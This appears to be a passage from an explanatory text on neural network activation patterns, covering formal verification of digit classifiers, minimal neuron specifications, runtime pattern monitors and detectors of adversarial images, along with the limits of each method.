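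The usual approach is to prove that the label stays the same within a small ball around one image, where no pixel changes by more than ε. In a 2021 verification competition, the largest ε for these digit networks was 0.05, on a scale where the range from black to white is 1. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel, so balls of this size around the training images contain none of the test images. Larger balls soon include inputs that the network misclassifies. Within 0.2 of one training image of a 1, the network assigned some inputs to three other digits.

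Researchers can also combine the two approaches by checking only the inputs in a ball that match the partial pattern. Geng and colleagues took seven images from the competition whose balls were known to contain a misclassified input. After they added the partial patterns with δ at 0.99, Marabou verified all seven at an ε of 0.05 and six at 0.3. The results were weaker on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. At an ε of 0.12, ten times the competition's value, Marabou verified three of seven images and ruled out only one wrong class for each.

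### Fixing fewer neurons

Many of the fixed neurons turn out to be unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove them one at a time. They let a neuron take either state and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free, and otherwise they fix it again. On a digit network of the same size, this greatly increased the share of test images that matched:

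| Digit | Neurons fixed at first | Test images matched | Neurons fixed at the end | Test images matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |

This work also counts a pattern as valid if its proof holds only inside a ball around an image, so some of these figures may rest on weaker proofs than the earlier one for the digit 1. The method is slow because it calls the verifier once for each neuron fixed at the start. A faster version that frees random groups of neurons needed only 33 calls for the digit 0. Its final pattern fixed 532 neurons and matched 93% of test images.

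This is the best evidence that a compact condition on neurons can stand for a whole class, but it doesn't explain much. A list of 480 neuron states is too long to read, and Geng and colleagues leave the meaning of the individual neurons to future work. A class can also have several minimal patterns, and which one the method finds depends on which neurons it tries to free first, so a neuron's presence in one pattern doesn't show that the network needs it. Smaller networks give shorter lists. In a breast tumour classifier with 32 neurons per layer, the method reduced the pattern for one class from 102 neurons to 31.

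Verification does not yet scale to large networks. For VGG-19, Geng and colleagues could only estimate which of 8,192 neurons mattered, using adversarial examples. The estimated patterns rejected all 100 adversarial versions of each selected image. However, the test used only images that matched their class's pattern before the attack, and on average a pattern matched only about 40% of its class's ordinary training images. A monitor this strict would reject most ordinary images too. The test also compared attacked images with the pattern for their original class, whereas a monitor would need to use the pattern for the class that the network wrongly assigned.

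### Telling adversarial images apart

Other detectors target adversarial images specifically. *SafetyNet* (2017) turns the outputs of a late ReLU layer into a binary or four-level code and trains a second classifier to recognise the codes that adversarial images produce. An attacker then has to fool the network and also produce a code that the second classifier accepts. This is difficult because the code changes in jumps, which leaves almost no gradient to follow. In 2018, however, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that defences that rely on hiding gradients can give a false sense of security.

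Jamil, King and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for individual neurons that are usually on for ordinary images and off for adversarial ones, or the reverse. They recorded all 17 ReLU layers of a ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and on adversarial copies of them. No neuron separated the two groups perfectly. The best five were in the expected state for at least 77% of each group, and a majority vote among them was 83% accurate. A vote among many weaker neurons was 89.8% accurate on new images. When they selected neurons again using examples of a second kind of attack, accuracy on that attack was 90.8%.

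These figures come from tests in which half the images were adversarial. In the first experiment, the detector caught about 96% of the attacks but also flagged about 14% of the ordinary photographs. If only one image in 1,000 were adversarial, fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. Jamil and colleagues selected the neurons using examples of the attack they wanted to detect. They leave open whether the method recognises adversarial images specifically or any unusual image.

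The sizes of nearby regions may also indicate that an input is unusual. Cole (2024), in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, compared 6,200 ImageNet photographs with their adversarial versions. Cole drew lines of equal length through each image in random directions and counted the neurons in a ResNet-18 that differed between the two ends. Fewer differences suggest larger regions. When the ends were a distance of 1 from the image, the adversarial version had fewer differences in 87% of pairs, even though the attacks were not designed using this network.

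But the result depends heavily on distance. A share of 50% would mean no difference between the two groups, and the share was 61% at a distance of 0.001, 37% at 64, and 62% at 512. The adversarial images were typically about 490 away from the originals. Cole suggests that the ordinary photographs may be closer to the network's decision boundaries, where region sizes vary more. The measurements for the two groups also overlap so much that they are useful only for comparing an image with its own altered version, and a real detector would have only one of the two.

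### Unfamiliar patterns and wrong answers

A pattern monitor can work even if its digits have no meaning, since random boundaries also tend to keep similar inputs together. Its success is therefore weak evidence that regions are units of meaning.

A warning also does not explain why the input is unusual. In the stop-sign example, the pattern 011101 could come from a sign in fog, a sign with a sticker, or a red advertisement. The four digits that differ from the nearest stored pattern show which neurons behaved unexpectedly. But this explains the warning only if someone already knows what those neurons represent, which is unlikely if they are polysemantic.

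A monitor can also fail in the opposite way, when a misclassified input produces a normal pattern. If the monitor checks only the pattern and the predicted class, it cannot distinguish a misclassified image from a correctly classified one that shares both. Cheng and colleagues leave misclassified training images out of the comfort zone, but this does not prevent the problem. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such methods, notes that they generally don't specify how to treat the patterns of inputs that resemble the training data but are misclassified. One remedy it describes is to set limits on neurons' values that exclude the values seen in wrong predictions, and to warn when too many neurons exceed those limits.

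Formal proof does not solve this problem, because it establishes which label the network gives, not whether that label is correct. In the 2022 digit experiment with δ at 0.99, 24 test images matched the partial pattern of a digit other than their own. If those patterns were all verified, the network would be certain to misclassify these images, and their activation patterns would look normal. Geng and colleagues note that some of these images would also mislead people, such as a 7 that looks like a 1.
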